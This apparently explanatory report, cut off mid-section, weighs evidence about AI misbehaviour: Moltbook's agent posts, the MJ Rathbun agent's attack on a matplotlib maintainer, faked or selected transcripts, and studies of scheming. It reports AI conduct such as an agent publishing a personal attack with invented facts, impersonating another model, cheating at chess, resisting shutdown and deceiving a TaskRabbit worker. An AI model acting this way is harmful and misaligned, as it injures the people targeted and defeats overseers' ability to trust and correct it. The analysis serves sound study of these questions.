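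For a single account, very short gaps between long texts are more useful than the coefficient. Lewis found that an agent called eudaemon_0 had posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. It had also posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Software must have submitted them, and at that volume a model almost certainly composed them. But the agent's owner had it building a security tool for agents, and it posted mostly about trust and security. The timing and volume of the comments don't show whether that assignment steered what the model wrote.

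### How rare the hostile posts were

The viral manifestos were a tiny part of what agents posted. Zhang and colleagues searched 137,485 posts from Moltbook's first nine days for keywords and counted 13,644 (9.9 per cent) as pro-human and 646 (0.5 per cent) as anti-human. Nearly nine in ten were neither. They describe the hostile material as marginal and often satirical.

About one in every 213 posts was hostile, but that still gave anyone looking for hostile posts 646 to choose from. A screenshot of one is therefore almost no evidence of what agents on the site usually wrote, even if the screenshot is genuine and a model wrote every word. With so many posts, a few manifestos would have been likely even if nearly every agent was friendly.

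But the ratio is an imperfect measure of how agents feel about people. Keyword searches miss irony and can't show whether a human wrote a post. The friendly posts had been steered too, since the site had suggested writing about helping one's human. A reader who discounts a manifesto because an owner may have asked for it should equally discount a grateful post that follows the site's suggestion.

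Moltbook's ranking also made hostile posts easier to find. Zhang and colleagues flagged some posts as attacks, including anti-human rhetoric and attempts to manipulate other agents. These posts had an average score of 309, compared with 51 for other posts. The top four posts were all in this category, and the first, "NUCLEAR WAR", had 730,718 upvotes.

Those votes may not mean that agents agreed. "NUCLEAR WAR" had 27 times as many upvotes as there were agents in the data, and another post on the site contained working code for casting many votes at once. The other three top posts came from SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, three of the four accounts that Li believes one person was running. So some of the site's most prominent calls for AI liberation, whether written by a person or a model, were probably prominent because a person used a script.

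Crustafarianism may also have been a smaller movement than the headlines suggested. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread from one AI agent to another, found that a single agent had written most of the posts about it. Its posts included a command that would overwrite another agent's files with the religion's teachings, but fewer than ten posts from anyone else passed the command on. The study concludes that probably no such idea spread successfully by itself on Moltbook, despite several attempts.

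### The agent that attacked a developer

In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's background, published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking him, and later posted an apology. Shambaugh investigated, and an anonymous person eventually came forward as the agent's operator. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, sets out the evidence for three explanations.

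Shambaugh gives odds for three explanations of the attack. The first, at 75 per cent, is that the agent wrote and published it without anyone ordering, reviewing or approving it. The second, at 20 per cent, is that the operator told the agent to attack, or saw the attack coming and approved it. The third, at 5 per cent, is that there was no autonomous agent, and a person wrote the post or produced it by prompting a chatbot.

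The strongest evidence is the record of activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. The code change, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity. One person could hardly have worked that long without a break, so software probably did much of the work. As with Moltbook, though, the record cannot show whether somebody sent the agent a message during that time. Bollinger and colleagues cite a days-long burst of coding as an example of evidence that is easy to fake.

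The writing supports the same conclusion. The agent published posts of about 1,000 words back to back, after more research than Shambaugh thinks a person could have done in the time. The posts contained invented facts and were full of headings, bold type, lists and dashes. The operator's post rambled and had spelling mistakes. It also used curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts used straight ones, which suggests that the operator wrote in a word processor and pasted the text in. Any one of these signs would be easy to fake, but together they make it unlikely that the same person typed everything.

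This evidence does little to separate the first explanation from the second, because an agent ordered to "write something nasty about him" would also have worked through the night, invented facts and used straight apostrophes. In the terms used for live demonstrations, the likelihood ratio between the two explanations is close to 1.

Most of the evidence that separates them comes from the operator. The operator describes the project as a social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. By this account, the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says that the only response to the criticism that followed was "you should act more professional". The published statement, which is the most important document in the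 case, also contains the words "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The writer probably left out a "not", since the sentence stands between two denials.

| Evidence | What it supports | Does it depend on the operator's word? |
|---|---|---|
| 59 hours of continuous activity | Software did much of the work | No |
| Long posts in quick succession, with invented facts | A model composed them | No |
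| Differences in style and apostrophes | The agent's posts and the operator's had different authors | Partly: the operator could have written in a false style |
| The agent's comments that guidance came only after the attack | Nobody intervened beforehand | Partly: the operator could have told the agent to write them |
| The persona file | The agent had a combative character | Largely: a matching copy is on the agent's blog, but the operator could post there |
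| No order and no review | The agent acted alone | Entirely |
| Only short, infrequent messages | The operator barely supervised it | Entirely |

Shambaugh also considers motives. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if someone were using it to stir up trouble, and there was little reason to expect the post to become famous. But the operator stayed anonymous, gave a half-hearted apology and left the agent running for six days after the attack. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story going viral, although Shambaugh suspects opportunists. One reader commented that the attack was too unlike the rest of the agent's blog to be the agent's own idea, and suspected that a person was using the agent to play a role.

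Shambaugh's order of likelihood seems right, but the gap between 75 and 20 per cent depends on believing an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part. The 5 per cent is better supported, though it may be too high, because The Shamblog supports it with an early study that supposedly attributed 54 per cent of Moltbook activity to people posing as bots. This is apparently Li's figure for accounts with irregular timing, which does not measure activity or show that those accounts belonged to people posing as bots.

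### What "autonomous" leaves open

Even if nobody ordered the attack, somebody set up the agent that carried it out. An OpenClaw agent has a persona file, SOUL.md, that describes its character in plain English. The agent reads this file each time it wakes, so the file works as part of its system prompt. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, argues that harmful posts need not reflect the agent's own intentions, because an operator can write the harmful behaviour into such files.

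The operator published Rathbun's file. OpenClaw's standard version, as Lewis quotes it, opens with the statement that the agent is not a chatbot and is "becoming someone". Rathbun's included the line "Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech, not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you" and not be an asshole. Nothing in it mentioned attacking anyone. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safety training.

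Wilson and colleagues tested how much a persona file can change an agent's behaviour. They ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents used the same model and differed only in their persona files. The one with the standard file used 10.8 phrases of disagreement, such as "I disagree" or "however", per 100 sentences, while one whose file made it a contrarian used 32.7. Average length ranged from 9 words for an agent told to speak rarely to 261 for one told to explain things. Among agents with the standard file but different models, the rate of disagreement varied less, from 10.8 to 20.2.

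The experiment had only one agent for each persona, and the instruction that activated these agents reminded them to follow their personality. It also measured disagreement by counting words like "however", which is very different from measuring personal attacks. Still, a few paragraphs of description tripled how often an agent disagreed. A file about gods who don't stand down plausibly made an angry reply to a rejection more likely, though nobody has measured by how much.

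It is also unclear who wrote the file. If the agent acted autonomously, Shambaugh considers two explanations. The operator may have written the file more or less as published, making the attack a foreseeable result of carelessness. Or the agent may have gradually rewritten its own character, since the standard file includes an invitation to do this. Some lines have a person's spelling mistakes, while others read like a model's prose. The operator claims not to know when "Don't stand down" and the line on free speech appeared, and mentions that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem by not letting their agents edit their persona files.

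So "autonomous" can describe an agent that followed its owner's combative instructions or one that gradually became combative while unsupervised. The first case would mainly be evidence about the owner. The second would be better evidence of how such agents behave on their own, although the owner would still have chosen not to supervise it.

A dated history of changes to the persona file would help to separate the two, and a log of everything the model received before it wrote the attack would show whether the operator had asked for it. Shambaugh has neither record. With both, researchers could give the same model the same rejection many times, using Rathbun's persona file in some runs and the standard one in others, and count how often it wrote an attack. They would first need to know which model wrote the original, because the operator switched between models from different companies so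 that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

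## Checking transcripts and accounting for selected answers

Most people see an AI's alarming remark in a transcript, which may be a screenshot, a link or quoted text. A careful reader checks whether the transcript is real, whether it is complete, how many attempts lie behind it, and whether the answer survives a change of prompt. This order makes sense because there is no need to rerun a fabricated conversation.

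### Screenshots, links and logs

A screenshot is the weakest kind of record, since anyone can change the words on a web page in their own browser before capturing it. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VCT*, point out that people can also alter exported text without being noticed, and that platforms' sharing links often lead to content that can change later. In the American court cases they describe, trust in the chat logs depended on seized devices, admissions, or the assumption that nobody had tampered with the platform's copy.

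A share link is better evidence than a screenshot because it opens a page on the provider's own site. Readers should open the link themselves and check the domain, since a picture of a share page is only another screenshot. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) states that share links "cannot be doctored or faked". That is roughly right about the words on the page, but a link can still mislead readers about how those words were produced.

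A ChatGPT user can write custom instructions that apply to every chat. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, people who open a shared link do not see these instructions. Suppose a user writes, "Whenever I mention the weather, say that humans have had their turn," then asks whether it will rain and shares the chat. The model composed the reply and nobody altered it, but viewers see a threat that seems unprompted.

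OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can also be limited to a single response, without the conversation around it. The owner of a personal account can later update or delete the shared copy, so anyone relying on a link should save a dated copy. As further evidence, a poster can supply a data export, which includes the custom instructions. But the poster could have edited the file, or deleted the instructions before exporting the data.

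The most useful record is a full log, like the one a visitor should request after a live demonstration, together with any earlier turns and search results. Developers can keep one if they use a model through its API, which lets other programs send it requests. The log's owner can edit it, so it is more convincing if the provider holds a matching copy.

Xing and colleagues propose a way to make such records hard to alter. Their software computes a short code, called a hash, from each question and answer together with the hash of the previous pair. Changing one word therefore changes that hash and all later ones. When someone shares an excerpt, the user and the provider both sign its last hash, and a recipient can check the signatures without trusting the provider's web page. In their prototype, the extra data increased the storage for 21 kilobytes of text by 0.9 per cent.

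The design also keeps answers that a user replaces with the "regenerate" button. Each new answer starts a new branch, so the complete record of an account would show the discarded attempts. A signed excerpt would not, because the recipient can check only what the owner chose to share. *AEX* (2026), which proposes signed records for API requests, states two other limits: a signature does not prove that there was no hidden prompt or that a particular model produced the output.

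| Record | What it supports | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Little beyond the poster's word | Any change to the text |
| Share link, opened on the provider's site | The provider stored these words | Custom instructions, other attempts, the rest of the conversation |
| Data export | The conversation and the custom instructions | Edits to the file; instructions deleted beforehand |
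| Full log | What the model received and returned | Edits to the file; other runs |
| Signed excerpt | Nobody has altered the words since the signing | Attempts outside the excerpt; possibly a hidden prompt |

### A study built on shared transcripts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, used transcripts people had shared on X to look for "scheming", which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a share link.

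A cheap language model screened these posts, with instructions to keep doubtful ones, and passed 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored those posts, and 895 of them, about one in 205, scored at least 5 out of 9, the threshold for a credible report. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents.

They list four ways a report can mislead. The table's last column adds evidence that would test each possibility more directly.

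| Problem | How the study's filter handles it | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody faked the transcript | Excludes memes, jokes, scams and promotions; judges plausibility | A share link, or the provider's own log |
| The poster exaggerated or misdescribed the context | Marks down unclear context and likely misreadings | The full prompt and instructions |
| The model made an ordinary mistake | Treats doubtful cases as mistakes | Repeated runs of the same task |
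| The behaviour came from an experiment | Excludes posts that appear to describe tests | The operator's records of the set-up |

The filter assesses only the post, so it checks whether a story is plausible but does not verify it. An invented failure that is dull and believable may get through more easily than a bizarre but genuine one. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents, and they suggest contacting posters when more certainty is needed. They compare their data with Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected reactions to medicines. No single report is reliable there either, but a sudden rise in reports can justify an investigation.

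The scores also show how much doubt remains. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, which allows for partial evidence, minor behaviour or "some credibility concerns". Only 30 scored 7 or more. The single 8 was the matplotlib case, which relies heavily on an anonymous operator's account.

To test the scoring, two human experts and nine language models rated 52 posts. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with the experts' consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models.

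The model's closer agreement with the consensus does not make it a better judge than a person. The consensus was usually the average of two scores, which reduces the effect of each reviewer's quirks, so a third person might also have agreed with it more closely than the first two agreed with each other. The researchers also chose the best of nine models using the same 52 posts, which probably overstates its agreement a little. Most importantly, agreement does not measure authenticity, because two people and a model will all give a convincing forgery a high score.

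### Checking which model wrote a text

Even a genuine transcript may be labeled with the wrong model's name, and asking the model is not enough to check. One post in the collection describes an agent running on Kimi, a Chinese model, that failed to start Claude Opus as requested and then posed as Opus for seven hours.

Style is now a much better guide to whether an AI wrote a text than it used to be. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who had written it, without web access or a list of candidates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97 per cent of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents. So a reader who suspects that a person wrote an "AI manifesto" can test this if the text is long enough. The documents in the study averaged 751 words, and a two-line reply gives a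 detector much less evidence.

The same researchers asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. The best detector, Claude Fable 5.2, gave these results:

| What it had to name | Correct |
|---|---|
| The company, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | 99.8% |
| The company, for texts from the other eight | 35.1% |
| The exact model, for all texts | 10.7% |
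| The exact model, for texts from models released in 2026 | 1 of 1,792 texts |

A detector can therefore support the statement "an Anthropic model wrote this" but hardly ever "Claude Opus 5.5 wrote this". Even the attribution to Anthropic can be wrong. The three strongest detectors attributed at least 89 per cent of texts by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's outputs. If a detector labels nearly all Claude texts and nine in ten Kimi K3 texts as Claude, the likelihood ratio between those two sources is only about 1.1.

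Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, use a different method. They adapt one language model in five ways, each time to texts from a single family: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral or Llama. For a new text, they calculate how probable each version makes every word or piece of a word:

$$\ell_{k,t}=\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t},c_k)$$

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the piece at position t, y<sub><t</sub> is the text before it, and c<sub>k</sub> is the adaptation for family k. The method compares the five values at each position, limits how much any one position can count to prevent one unusual word from determining the result, and selects the family with the best average.

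The method was right 99.7 per cent of the time on kinds of text and model versions it had trained on. Accuracy fell to 98.0 per cent for new kinds of text, 84.3 per cent for newer versions of the models, and 74.3 per cent when both changed. Guessing among the five model families would give 20 per cent. The method is therefore likely to be right about an old screenshot from a known version, but about one answer in four could be wrong for a model released last month. It also always picks one of the five families, even if another company's model wrote the text.

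Someone who still has access to the service can test it directly. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from one-word answers, such as replies to a request for a random number, because models differ in which answers they give most often. It also cites an audit by Gao and co-workers in which a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models behaved differently from the published originals.

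A mismatch doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model, because honest providers choose their own temperature, default system prompt and software, usually without documenting them, as *API-TAIL* (2026) notes. A dishonest provider may send only a small share of requests to a cheaper model, so most answers will look right. *CertClaim* (2026) reviews three kinds of audit, which compare a service's answers, its characteristic mistakes or its choice of tools with those of the named model. All three compare the service with the named model in only one set-up, so a change of prompt can look like a change of model. They also test only what the service runs today, so they cannot identify the model behind a transcript from last year.

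### What a genuine transcript can leave out

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), an interview with a chatbot that Google was developing. The chatbot said that it meditated every day, had a soul and feared being turned off. Lemoine wrote in the introduction that he and a collaborator had combined several sessions and edited some of their own questions but none of LaMDA's answers.

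A copy of Lemoine's *Is LaMDA Sentient?* includes a longer note on method, apparently written for colleagues. According to the note, the transcript combined nine conversations, four that Lemoine held on 28 March and five that the collaborator held two days later. They sometimes reordered exchanges and merged answers, so a reply that looks like one long speech may have needed several prompts such as "go on". They offered colleagues the full conversations for comparison.

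This was unusually good disclosure for a viral transcript, and there is no reason to think that Lemoine invented anything. But the editing affected what readers were judging. According to the same note, LaMDA's personas could vary between conversations, so joining nine conversations under one name may have created a more consistent character than anyone had talked to. The editors also cut tangents that they thought had no direct bearing on sentience, but those tangents were evidence of how much the subject mattered to the chatbot.

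The questions also steered the answers. Lemoine asked which other topics "would help convince people that you're sentient", and LaMDA supplied one. A Google spokeswoman quoted by the Uehiro Oxford Institute said that LaMDA tended to follow "prompts and leading questions". The obvious check was to ask LaMDA, just as warmly, what would help convince people that it was not sentient.

In September 2020, the Guardian published a more heavily assembled text, using material written by OpenAI's GPT-3, under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020) describes how the article was made. GPT-3 was told to write 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and was given an opening to continue that included the words "Artificial Intelligence will not destroy humans. Believe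 me." Liam Porr, a student, generated eight versions, and the editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, combined the parts she found most thought-provoking.

So a person had written the article's most reassuring sentence, and the model's task was to continue from it. An editor's note below the article disclosed human help, but The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) objected that the headline gave a different impression. Fontanella-Khan replied that editors treat human writers the same way, and that printing all eight versions would have been too much. Her comparison works for judging whether the article was worth reading, but not for judging GPT-3, because a human columnist normally endorses the edited text, whereas the eight versions differed in style and argument. She called the result representative of what GPT-3 could produce at its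 best, which fairly describes a selected sample.

Lemoine and the Guardian both told readers about their editing. But an operator can change a model's apparent views without the person who shares the transcript knowing. This happened several times in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X.

In February, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation, PolitiFact reported. xAI engineer Babuschkin said that the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out and that Musk was not involved, according to Fortune (2025). On 14 May, another change to the system prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. xAI called this change unauthorised, The Decoder (2025) reported. The company said that whoever made it had bypassed its review process, and promised to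 publish Grok's system prompts from then on, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

Around the 4 July weekend, new instructions told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users soon noticed a shift to the right. Within days Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to The Decoder, xAI blamed instructions in the system prompt and removed them.

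A user could have posted an honest, uncut transcript of one of these answers and still left out the main reason for it. The instructions changed several times that July, so a reader would need the date, and perhaps the hour, to find the right version. Even that version might not explain the answer. When people asked the newer Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject, according to a company statement that Willison quotes. The search results then steered the answer, and neither the question nor the system prompt would reveal this.

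### How many attempts lie behind an answer

Suppose that a model gives a threatening answer with probability p each time somebody asks a certain question in a new conversation. The chance that it does not do so is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance of N harmless answers in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one threat is whatever remains:

$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^N$$

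If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance (p) of producing a threat, the chance that 200 attempts all produce harmless answers is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 0.13. So there is about an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one threat to show people. Sixty-nine attempts are enough for an even chance of getting one.

| Probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 200 attempts | 1 million attempts |
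|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 57% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 7.7% | 87% | Almost certain |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 18% | Almost certain |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.001% | 0.008% | 0.2% | 99.995% |

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Someone trying to get a model to produce a threat will usually reword the question after each failure, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. Ten answers within one conversation are also not independent attempts, because the earlier answers are part of the model's input for the later ones.

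Selection can also make a genuine answer nearly worthless as evidence. If a hostile model threatens people in 10 per cent of its answers and a friendly one does so in 0.1 per cent, a threat from a single, unselected attempt is 100 times as probable with the hostile model. If a presenter made 200 attempts and would have shown any threat that turned up, the ratio falls to about 5.5, because the hostile model is almost certain to produce at least one threat and the friendly model has an 18 per cent chance. After 10,000 attempts the ratio is practically 1, so the threat barely helps to tell the models apart.

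A viewer who doesn't know N, the number of attempts, can estimate how many the answer would likely take. If it would take a hundred thousand, a lone experimenter probably did not get it by luck, and the prompt or the model is worth examining. If fifty would be enough, anyone could have produced it in an afternoon.

For a popular chatbot, though, the relevant N is the total number of conversations across all users. If one answer in 100,000 is startling, a million chats should produce about ten such answers. Each of those ten users may have asked one ordinary question, got a strange reply and posted it in good faith. Readers then see ten alarming transcripts and none of the dull ones, even though no one cherry-picked. Moltbook's hostile posts reached the public in much the same way.

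The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues counted went through this kind of selection twice. Users decided what was worth posting, and the researchers then searched for posts with words that suggested scheming or a strong reaction. Nobody knows how many conversations produced the 698 incidents, so we can't calculate a rate from them. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. The researchers accept that the increase in incidents could reflect more misbehaviour, more use of agents, or better reporting.

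Selection can make a model look safe too. A company might report that its model produced no threats in 300 attempts. To see what this rules out, find the value of p at which 300 harmless answers would have only a 5 per cent chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. With no threats in 300 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 1 per cent, and with none in 3,000 it is about 0.1 per cent. A rate of 1 per cent would still mean 10,000 threats in a million conversations. The bound holds only if the company counted every attempt, and only for the kind of question it asked.

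### Rerunning the prompt

When the model is still available, anyone with API access can find out how often it gives the answer and how much the wording matters. Suppose that a transcript shows a model with a "rebel robot" persona. Someone asks why machines will have to replace people, and it answers with a threat. A small experiment needs four versions:

- **Original:** the same persona and question, with any earlier conversation and the same settings.
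- **Neutral wording:** the same persona, but the question is how people and machines will get along.
- **Opposite lead:** the same persona, but the question is why machines will always need people.
- **No persona:** the original question, without the rebel instructions.

Each version changes one thing about the original. Every run should start in a new conversation, and the runs should alternate between versions so that an unannounced update does not affect only one version. If the threat came late in a long exchange, the experimenter should paste in the earlier turns verbatim and might add a version without them.

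A hundred runs are enough for the original version. They measure a rate near 50 per cent to within about ten points, and if none of them contains a threat, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. In that case, either the transcript shows a rare answer or the set-up differs from the one that produced it. The other three versions need about 300 runs each, because their rates may be close to zero. If none of the 300 contains a threat, the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent. About 285 runs per version are also needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5 and 1 per cent at the 5 per cent significance level.

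That makes 1,000 answers, which should not be expensive. Desai and colleagues put the cost of analysing 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol at $27, and those documents were much longer than a typical chatbot reply.

The experimenter should write down what counts as a threat before reading any answers, then shuffle them and hide which version each came from. Two people can score a sample separately and report how well they agree. If a language model scores the rest, its scores should first match theirs on that sample.

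A rate based on a few hundred runs needs an interval to show its uncertainty. Wilson's formula is a good choice because it still works when the count is zero or very small:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed share of threats, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. The counts below are invented to show how a report might look.

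| Version | Threats | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62 of 100 | 62% | 52–71% |
| Neutral wording | 3 of 300 | 1% | 0.3–2.9% |
| Opposite lead | 0 of 300 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| No persona | 24 of 300 | 8% | 5.4–11.6% |

The upper limit for zero threats is slightly higher than the limit from the rule of three, because that rule puts all of the 5 per cent error on one side.

With these results, the transcript would be a fair sample of what its prompt produces, and readers would have no reason to suspect hundreds of discarded attempts. But most of the threats depended on combining the persona with the leading question, and removing either one made threats much rarer. A fifth version, with a neutral question and no persona, would come closest to ordinary use, though its rate of threats would not by itself establish the model's disposition.

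Reporters at The New York Times ran a related experiment on Grok. They used the API to ask the model 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that, when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt and named the left under a July prompt.

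By 11 July, the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the Times passage that FlowingData quotes. The Decoder reported that a version for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. That version served the same purpose as the one with no persona in the design above, and its answers are good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant.

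The count of questions is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose 22 answers had moved right and 14 left. If each answer were equally likely to move either way, at least 22 would move right about 12 per cent of the time. The size of each shift also matters, as does whether it recurs when the question is asked again, so a rerun needs many answers to each question.

### When the model has changed or gone

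Many transcripts remain in circulation after the model that produced them has been retired. If the provider still offers the dated version through its API, the experimenter should use that version rather than the one in the current app. If the developer published the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), anyone who kept a copy can run it indefinitely. The system prompt from the day of the transcript matters as much as the model. xAI has published system prompts for Grok, so the experimenter can look up the relevant one, as long as the published prompts match what xAI actually used.

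If only a newer version is available, its results apply only to that version. If it no longer makes the threat, that does not show that someone faked the old transcript, because the developer may have fixed the problem after seeing it. If the newer version gives the same answer in most runs, the old transcript is more believable, but the old version's rate is still unknown. Results from several neighbouring versions are better than results from one, particularly if they include versions from both before and after the transcript.

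Providers can also change a service without changing its name. Experimenters can check for this by asking the model the same set of short questions at the start and end of the experiment and comparing the spread of answers. A clear difference is a reason to repeat the runs, though it doesn't show whether the model, the settings or a hidden prompt has changed.

When no usable version of the system remains, the evidence has to come from whoever ran it at the time. The best substitute for a rerun is the complete set of original attempts, including the failures. All eight of GPT-3's outputs for the Guardian article would show how much the editor's choices mattered. Even a colleague at Google would have needed help to repeat the LaMDA interview, because the chat page did not show which model was behind the persona. Lemoine's note named the person to ask for that help.

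## What a generated statement shows about a model's dispositions

Suppose a model composed the threat in an alarming transcript, nobody edited it, and the same prompt produces much the same threat in most reruns. This shows that the model tends to make this threat in reply to this prompt. How strongly it suggests that the model would act on the threat, or make it in other circumstances, depends on what a model with no hostile disposition would have written in reply to the same prompt.

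### Models with and without the disposition

Let D be a disposition, such as a tendency to harm people when that serves the model's goals, and let ¬D be its absence. Let s be the statement and c the steering. If the steering itself reveals nothing about the model, Bayes' rule gives:

$$\frac{P(D\mid s,c)}{P(\neg D\mid s,c)}=\frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)}\times\frac{P(s\mid D,c)}{P(s\mid\neg D,c)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the statement barely changes the odds that the model has the disposition, however shocking or comforting it sounds. The figures below are invented, and each row starts from a one-in-a-thousand chance that the model has the disposition.

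| Statement and setting | Probability with the disposition | Probability without it | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance of the disposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat, from a model playing a rebel robot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.11% |
| A promise of friendship, from a model trained to reassure people | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| A threat, from a model sorting invoices | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 50% |

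Almost any model that follows instructions will make threats when given a sinister persona. A dangerous model trained to reassure people will make promises as readily as a safe one with the same training.

A threat that a model writes while processing invoices is much stronger evidence of a harmful disposition than one it writes when prompted to play a rebel robot, because nothing in the invoice task called for a threat. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a harmless model would do the same, perhaps because of a joke in one of the invoices, and that rate is hard to measure. Repeating the rebel-robot prompt a thousand times doesn't help much. Harmful models might respond with a threat 95 per cent of the time and harmless ones 90 per cent, but nobody knows the rates precisely enough to learn anything from such a small gap.

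The rebel robot's threat does show that the model is disposed to play villains on request. This is harmless when the model can only chat, but may matter if it can also send emails.

### What went wrong with the talking apes

Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to find out whether apes could learn language. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute use that episode to criticise research on AI "scheming".

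Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, like a child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like an invented compound. But the researchers mostly recorded the feats that impressed them and did not calculate how often such pairs would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first believed that chimpanzees could learn language, and he hoped to take his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to the African jungle as an interpreter. Then he recorded every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. The videos showed that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing the signs they hoped to see. One famous "sentence" of sixteen signs was a repeated demand for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

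The trainers of the chimpanzee Nim cued him without meaning to, just as the owner of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, cued the horse through his breathing. A leading question can cue a language model too. The model's cues are easier to find because they are in the prompt, so anyone with the full prompt can look for them.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that much of the evidence in scheming research is anecdotal, that many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, and that researchers describe their results in exaggerated language and rarely define what would count as scheming.

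The lack of controls is the most serious problem for anyone trying to infer a disposition. In one experiment on "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. A model that merely follows instructions would have done the same. In a chess experiment, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its games against a strong chess program. Summerfield and colleagues agree that this was cheating, but point out that the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, which could have been bad moves.

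Some studies give a model a goal to achieve "at all costs", then tell it to shut down, and report that it sometimes resists. Critics of these studies offer a useful thought experiment in which someone instructs a model to recommend one dessert and then tells it that another is better. If the model wavers as often as it resists shutdown, the resistance may be ordinary confusion about conflicting instructions. That would change the explanation but not the practical problem, because the model would still have failed to shut down.

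A model has been compared to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one. The comparison works well for statements but less well for agents, because an actor playing a blackmailer doesn't send real threats, while a model playing one may be able to send them by email.

### The TaskRabbit story

The best-known anecdote comes from OpenAI's report on its GPT-4 model. As people usually tell it, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and pretended to be blind so the worker would solve it. The New York Times later reported the episode in the article "How Could AI Destroy Humanity".

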